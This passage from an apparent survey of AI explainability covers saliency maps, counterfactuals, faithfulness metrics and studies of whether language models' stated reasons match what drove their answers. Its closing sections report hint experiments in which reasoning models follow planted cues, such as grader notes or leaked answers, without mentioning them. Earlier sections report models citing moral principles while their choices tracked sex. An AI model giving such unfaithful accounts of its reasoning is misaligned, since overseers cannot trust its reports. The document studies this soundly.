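Pixel maps are often noisy, so many people use Grad-CAM, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. A network of this type contains channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to patterns in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, usually in the last layer that has channels, and averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarser than a pixel map and omits evidence against the class.

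Neither kind of map shows what the network does with the area it highlights. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. To find such a change, a program takes the original case x, the desired output y′ and a measure of distance d, and searches for a new case x′ that minimises

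λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term keeps the output near the target, and the second keeps the new case near the old one. The program repeats the search with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce new cases that differ from the old one in only a few features.

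They tried the search on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. When they measured distance without adjusting for the features' different scales, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. When they adjusted for scale and used the same network, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

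For black students, the search also changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network used race. For white students, it did not change race, even though the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Each counterfactual shows only one way to get a different result, so they recommend offering several.

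### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. It writes its chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, in the same way. If the bank asks a model to assess an application and it writes "her debts are high" before "refuse", those words are part of the input when it writes "refuse". They can therefore affect the decision, but they don't have to, because the model might have reached the same answer from the application alone. The chain of thought also leaves out the arithmetic behind each token, so the applicant's postcode could have made the model more likely to write about her debts without being mentioned there.

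*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) uses "self-explanation" for a language model's own justification of its output. When someone asks for one after the answer, the model processes the conversation so far, including the answer, and continues it. It uses the same parameters and can draw on internal numbers it calculated for the earlier text, but nothing in the procedure makes the explanation report them. If a loan officer changed the recorded answer to "approve" and then asked why, the model might well produce good reasons for approving.

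### Features and circuits inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's components together produce its output. Researchers start with the network's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Because a single activation often blends several things, they often train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, a technique called dictionary learning. Researchers also call these patterns features, although the patterns are inside the network rather than in the input data. To name a feature, they look at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

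Researchers then trace which features strengthen or weaken others, and call a group of features that does a particular job a circuit. For instance, when a language model answers a question about the capital of Japan, one layer might represent Japan and another might represent capital cities, and the combination might lead to "Tokyo". To check this explanation, researchers can switch a feature off and see whether the answer changes as expected. They can also add noise to the activations until the model fails, then restore the original activations in one place at a time to find which ones bring the answer back.

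The list of patterns never reproduces the activations perfectly, so the account omits whatever the patterns don't capture. People name the patterns according to their own interpretations. A circuit that explains the answer to one question may not explain the answer to the next. Afroogh and colleagues add that the account may itself be complex, which makes it less useful to a loan officer.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe an explanation as a model of a model. They accept that a circuit gives us more information than a list of feature scores, but the added information is about the network, not the world.

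### Two senses of "post hoc"

"Post hoc" can mean that an explanation came later than the output, or that a different process made it from the one that decided.

| Kind of explanation | Later than the output? | Made by a different process? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box rule | The rule exists before the output | No |
| LIME | Yes | Yes, a second model |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes, repeated runs with features filled in |
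| Saliency map | Yes | Yes, a backward pass through the same network |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Yes, a search over other inputs |
| Chain of thought | No | Not entirely, since the text feeds into the answer |
| Self-explanation after the answer | Yes | Yes, a new computation in the same network |
| Features and circuits | Usually | Yes, though it examines the numbers that produced the output |

When an explanation is produced matters much less than how it is produced. If the bank used a points table to refuse an applicant, the table is still a faithful explanation when the bank prints it a month later. MYCIN's answers to HOW also came after its conclusions, but the program took them from a record of the rules it had applied. Conversely, reasons written before a decision could have no effect on it, as would happen if a bank had one program write the reasons and then had another program decide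 without receiving them.

An explanation produced by a different process from the answer may not match how the model reached that answer, but it can still be accurate. The bank can check the counterfactual by running its model with an income of £45,000. An explanation that comes from inside the model can also be unfaithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word when it processes another. They are part of the computation that produces the answer, and some researchers treated them as a built-in explanation until others found that they could be unfaithful. The paper calls an explanation post hoc if people apply it to a finished model design, which is close to the second sense of the term.

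### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin wrote that separate explanations for black boxes, models too complicated to read or kept secret by their owners, "must be wrong". If a readable explanation matched a bank's black box for every possible applicant, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and throw the black box away. If the bank still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it for some applicants, and an applicant usually can't tell whether she is one of them. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. She wants banks and courts to use readable models instead.

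Her second argument, I think it is fair to say, is the more damaging one, because it applies even where the outputs match.

Rudin considers a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again, using their age and criminal history but not their race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model could match most of its predictions with a rule based on race. The explanation "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" would then fit most of the predictions but be false about how the model made them. Rudin believes this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a secret commercial model that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on it too, but Rudin says COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age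 and criminal history. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that a weighted sum and a tree can give identical predictions on test data but get different patterns of SHAP scores.

This second argument exposes a gap in the first. If two models can agree on every output while using different features, then an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it and still not describe accurately how it works. The first argument does establish that if the bank really needs a black box, no readable substitute can reproduce all of its outputs. The 90% figure is also less decisive than it looks, because if the errors fall mainly on applicants with short payment histories, and the bank knows this, the explanation may still be useful for everyone else.

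Many explanations aren't meant to substitute for the model. "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000" can be exactly true, though it is incomplete because it doesn't show how the model would decide other applications. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise claimed only that LIME should be faithful near the case in question. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can be true within stated limits. Oh admits that he has no measure of what limits would be sufficient. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds a practical reason for keeping approximate explanations, citing an experiment by Wang and Yin in which such explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with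 its input.

But a partial account can be true and still give us almost no information. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who knows only the general type of model the bank uses. She sees one decision, which rules out every model of that type that would have produced a different one. Then she sees a correct explanation. They call the explanation informative if it further narrows down the model's possible decisions for a random sample of other applicants.

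An explanation of one decision often doesn't show how a complicated model decides other cases. Bending any smooth model slightly in a tiny region around one applicant can give the gradient there any value without changing the decisions for everyone in the sample, so knowing the gradient doesn't narrow down what those decisions are. SHAP scores have a similar problem for decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant, so a deep tree can give any outputs for the remaining cases as long as the average stays the same.

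Exact rules are more informative, however complicated the model is. For example, the bank might be able to state that its model approves everyone with an income above £40,000 and no missed payments. If the rule holds for only 99% of such people, Günther and colleagues count it as uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, since any particular sample could consist of exceptions. That standard is very strict, because a person drawn at random from the group would still have a 99% chance of approval, and most overseers would want to know that. But it is the right standard for someone who needs a guarantee about her own case.

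Günther and colleagues also prove that the same methods become informative when the model is known to be simple enough, for example a tree of limited depth or a model whose gradient can't change too quickly. A counterfactual is also informative if it is certain to be the nearest one, because every closer case must then get the original decision, but practical searches don't guarantee finding the nearest one. The applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough can't conclude that £50,000 would be too, unless the bank also guarantees that a higher income never counts against anyone.

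## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

The bank can't check its explanation of a refusal against a true account, because it has none. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures something else that should accompany faithfulness, such as whether the score changes when an engineer removes a factor the explanation names. Such a test can fail a faithful explanation or pass an unfaithful one.

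Jacovi and Goldberg argue against two ways of judging whether an explanation is faithful. The first is to compare it with the reasons people think the model should have had. A model also has a basis for its wrong answers, so a faithful explanation of a mistake may look absurd. The second is to infer faithfulness from how well people perform with the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would probably learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with what the model used to reach its answers.

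They found that the tests in use rest on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

None of these assumptions holds in general. Two models can make the same predictions while using different features, and features often interact. The assumptions work better for catching unfaithful explanations than for certifying faithful ones, because a single counterexample can count against a method, while proving it faithful might require checking every possible input.

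### Deleting the features that are said to matter

Suppose an explanation attributes a refusal to payment history and debts. An engineer can blank out those two facts, run the network again and see how far its score for "refuse" falls. This measure is called comprehensiveness, and a large fall suggests that the refusal depended on those facts. She can also measure sufficiency by keeping the two facts and blanking out everything else. If the score hardly falls, the two facts were enough to produce the refusal. When the explanation gives every feature a number, she can check how well the numbers predict the change in the score as she removes features. The average squared error is called infidelity.

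These measures can disagree about which explanation is best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a model with four features, A, B, C and D, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. The paper then compares three explanations, measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency on each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

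| Explanation's numbers for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match what happens when the engineer removes one feature at a time. But with only A and B left, the score is 1 out of 20. The model needs at least one of C and D, so each looks unimportant when removed alone, even though removing both ruins the model's performance.

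Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because the form of an explanation doesn't determine what it means. A list of two features might mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and the same list can be true in one sense and false in the other. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common notation. The criteria differed in which altered inputs they used, which responses counted in the explanation's favour and how they combined the results. An auditor who reports that an explanation is faithful should therefore name the criterion and say why it suits the purpose.

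This choice can matter a lot to someone who is refused credit. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to pick the reasons given in refusal letters, by comparing the applicant with an approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

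Ranking each factor by the effect of removing it alone also has a flaw. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues think the Shapley ranking's case is weakened here because the letters are meant to help people correct errors, but they don't find that this purpose supplies a replacement rule.

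Deletion can also mislead because the training data included no applications with debts or payment history missing. The network's score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how much those facts contributed to the original decision. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the model after removing the features, but retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from the remaining features.

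### Randomising the model

A cruder check, which doesn't require defining "depends on", is to change the network and see whether the explanation changes too, as it should. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

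When Adebayo and colleagues removed everything a network had learned, its plain gradient and Grad-CAM saliency maps changed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, still gave almost the same picture. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model or training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

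People could not reliably tell by looking which methods had passed. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while an image goes from blank to complete, the outline of a bird was still visible in the explanation after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, lost any relation to those in the original explanation almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

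In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

A method that fails these tests can't help an engineer debug a network, since a broken network would get the same map as a working one. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a program that computed the gradient map and then moved every pixel to the wrong place would also produce output that changes with the parameters.

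Even when a method fails the parameter test, the choice of images may be the reason. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and different networks learned to name different objects. Guided Backprop then passed because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different for a random network. The plain gradient also passed. In a picture of one object on a plain background, a good map and a useless one may trace the same outline because there is little else to highlight.

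### Planting a known basis

The two-object images are informative because the experimenters controlled what the network needed to use. Researchers can do something similar with language models. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits a model's knowledge so that one copy treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" to the same question, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful only for the first copy.

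Researchers can use the two copies to test measures of faithfulness. A good measure should give the Berlin explanation a higher score for the Berlin copy than for the London copy. Earlier comparisons used random scores as their unfaithful explanations, which are much easier to tell from a faithful explanation than a fluent sentence that differs from it by one word. The method depends on the edit having worked, and in some tasks one explanation may be faithful to both copies. In another kind of test, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

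An engineer could also use planting to get the rates the auditor needs in the postcode example, by training some loan models that have to use postcode and others that never receive it. However, a method that does well on planted cases may do badly on cases that arise in ordinary training.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Google's model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a small function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

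Karvonen and colleagues then asked other language models to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that translate a network's activations into words or named features. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier experiments on models trained to have a hidden quirk. In this test, none of them improved the predictions for either of the main models studied, with any of the three families of predictor. The tools' outputs often described both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

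### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict a system's output on related inputs. How well an observer can do this is called simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test the self-explanations of 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

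1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, answers a question with two possible answers and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a similar case, which they call a counterfactual.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the counterfactual. It guesses how the first model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
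4. The first model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check both guesses.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who may leave, incomes and a bank's marketing campaign, and the seventh contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, the counterfactual was another record in the dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that alters one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

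Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because the possible gain was only 0.10. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means predictors did better without them.

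Every model's explanations improved average accuracy across the five predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Explanations from very small models helped least, but NSG showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

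These results show how well explanations help a reader predict a model's answers, not outcomes for patients or employees. Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG, yet it was right about heart disease only 51.2% of the time, so its explanations would have been a poor guide to whether a patient had the disease.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

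| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One pair of cases shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than two years, while Claude's focused on her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. In the counterfactual, she had three to five years of service and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's new answer correctly when they had its own explanation and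 incorrectly when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is probably real, because it appeared in every model family, but it is small. Around nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. This may be partly because the models reach their answers in similar ways, in which case another model's explanation could be largely accurate. But some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected far too many changes. The predictor Qwen3 32B expected a different answer in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. An explanation that merely made the first answer sound firm could produce some of that reduction. The two predictors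 that were best without explanations gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

Some explanations were also very bad, which the averages don't show. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates, while most of the larger commercial models had rates between 6% and 9%. Some of these predictions might have been wrong anyway, but in other cases the explanation clearly pointed to the wrong prediction.

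In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that this is generally better than actively steering into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle against active harm and then reversed its choice in the same way. An overseer who read only the first explanation would have seen a respectable moral principle and no mention of sex.

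Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for the diabetes records. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%. Outside the dilemmas, misleading explanations weren't generally linked to sensitive characteristics. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

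A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some prediction errors are unavoidable. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3 32B repeatedly and estimated that a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question would still reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

### Is predicting behaviour the same as describing the basis?

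Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria a model uses to decide, and that anyone who knows those criteria can predict the model better. LIME works on a similar principle. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, likewise treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. The approach exposed the false moral principle without anyone looking inside GPT-5.2. It also tests whether a model would decide differently if one fact changed, which overseers often want to know.

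A false explanation can also predict a model's outputs well. In Rudin's example, an explanation based on race would help an observer guess most of the model's outputs, though the model used only age and criminal history. Testing the explanation on people who don't fit the usual correlation between race and criminal history would expose the error, but a test drawn from real records will include fewer of them.

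An explanation can also predict well but be incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's answer, yet omit a cue in the prompt that influenced that answer. The paper distinguishes this incompleteness from unfaithfulness. The distinction is reasonable, but the omission still matters to an auditor if the missing cue is the applicant's race.

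An explanation may contribute little to good predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. They chose the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

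Hiding the labels behind names such as "Class 0" stops a predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only linked Class 0 with "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier recognised surgeons.

Mayne and colleagues' design avoids much of this. The predictor knows the model's first answer with or without the explanation, and NSG counts only the improvement, so revealing that answer doesn't raise an explanation's score. But an explanation that improves predictions still may not describe the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and expressly not as an account of the model's internal computation.

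Success at prediction is good evidence for a claim about the system such as "this model would change its answer if the tenure were longer", at least for cases like those in the test. That is enough for many overseers, but not for someone who fears that the model will behave differently in untested situations or that it has an incentive to hide its reasons. Mayne and colleagues say they don't know how faithfulness in their ordinary tasks relates to faithfulness when a model might be trying to conceal something. They also warn that an average can't provide the worst-case guarantees that safety sometimes requires.

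### Do more correct explanations help people understand?

The predictors in those experiments were language models, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave a similar task to 200 people. Each person saw wandering lines on unlabelled graphs and had to predict whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. Each line had a short section with a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, and the rest was random. A coloured band marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly relied on.

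The researchers generated the lines and classifications themselves, without an AI, so they knew exactly what the classifications were based on and could control how wrong the explanations were by sliding the band sideways. The band covered all of the important section for one group and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. People practised on 20 lines, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted the classifications of another 20 without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right. Afterwards, people described the pattern they thought the AI used.

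| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy of predictions | People who named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations helped, but unevenly. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and the further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The gap between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which the band is of little use. If so, raising a method's score on a faithfulness test from 55% to 70% may not help its users. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a badly placed band is worse than none.

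Even in the 100% group, whose explanations were perfect, some people did very well while others stayed close to guessing. The band showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. Of the 23 who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, only 12 named the true pattern. Nine named a wrong one, and two said they had found none or described only the coloured band. The other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, but people, too, can apparently predict a system well while giving a false account of it.

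The simulated AI always followed the rule that generated the lines, so an explanation that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the task. Baer and colleagues note that a real model may learn a spurious pattern, in which case an accurate explanation of the model would be wrong about the task. They suggest varying these two kinds of accuracy separately in a future study.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct explanations, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right, yet 40% of the first group and 37% of the second agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

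## Do a language model's stated reasons report what moved it?

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

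Nisbett and Wilson think that people who answer such questions often judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember how they decided. In another of their experiments, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read it thought it had added to the impact. The other students, who were shown the description afterwards, predicted almost exactly the same effect. So the students who had read the passage with the description apparently learned nothing about its influence that an outsider couldn't guess. On this view, people get their reasons right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an observer would probably get them right too.

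Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. Critics also complained that their paper never defined "mental processes", and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that the participants had some access to their own. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that people's reports of their thinking can be very valuable when combined with other data. Much depends on when people give the report. The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, rather than thinking aloud while they decided.

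Language models produce both kinds of text. A self-explanation comes after the answer, like the shoppers' reasons, and a chain of thought comes before it.

### A model's account of its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum's approximate size. The other works out only the last digit, because the model has learned that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

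Other models also add numbers in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining rotations, much like adding hours on a clock face.

The mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not very surprising given how it was trained. It learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the 1, but it learned to add through small adjustments to its parameters that reduced its errors. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. The bank's letter-writing program had the same problem, although in Haiku a single network does both the adding and the explaining.

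Anyone can follow the steps in the schoolbook explanation and confirm that the answer is 95, but those steps are not how the model got it. That doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to check the sum. If she wants to know where the model will fail, the explanation could mislead her, because carrying works for numbers of any length and the model's own method may not.

Models do have some knowledge of themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but notes that this leaves open whether they can report what influenced the answer. Similarly, a person can know that she is bad at mental arithmetic without knowing how she does it. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were slightly more helpful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations were.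 This suggests that models also have some access to the causes of their answers, but not much.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, researchers need a known influence, so they add one themselves. In a typical hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers infer that the hint caused the change and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

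As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They planted biases, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their reasoning. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to work through problems in writing before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint and questions from two standard knowledge tests. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not take length as a sign that the reasoning was complete.

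These percentages are the rates that the auditor in the postcode example needed. Suppose she puts the probability that a hint influenced an answer at 0.5, and assumes that when a hint has no influence, the reasoning still cites it 5% of the time. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, her estimate falls only to 0.44 for a model that acknowledges real influences 25% of the time, but to about 0.10 for one that acknowledges them 90% of the time.

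Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, a data tag labelled as the answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer that someone had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning in each case relied on the hint. Young also ran a cruder check that separately counted words related to the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer. The results for eight of the models were as follows.

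| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
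| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models acknowledged hints between 56.3% and 62.8% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better.

Young infers from the last two columns that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in their answers. A keyword count may not support that inference, since a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's final answer will never learn about the hint.

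The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "professor said", and used a panel of three other models to judge the rest. Under this procedure, 97.3% of the reasoning influenced by the professor counted as faithful, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Apparently the models often mentioned the professor but then presented other reasons as the basis for their answer.

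DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 test and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the tests. So we can't assume that a rate from one hint test applies to a new kind of influence.

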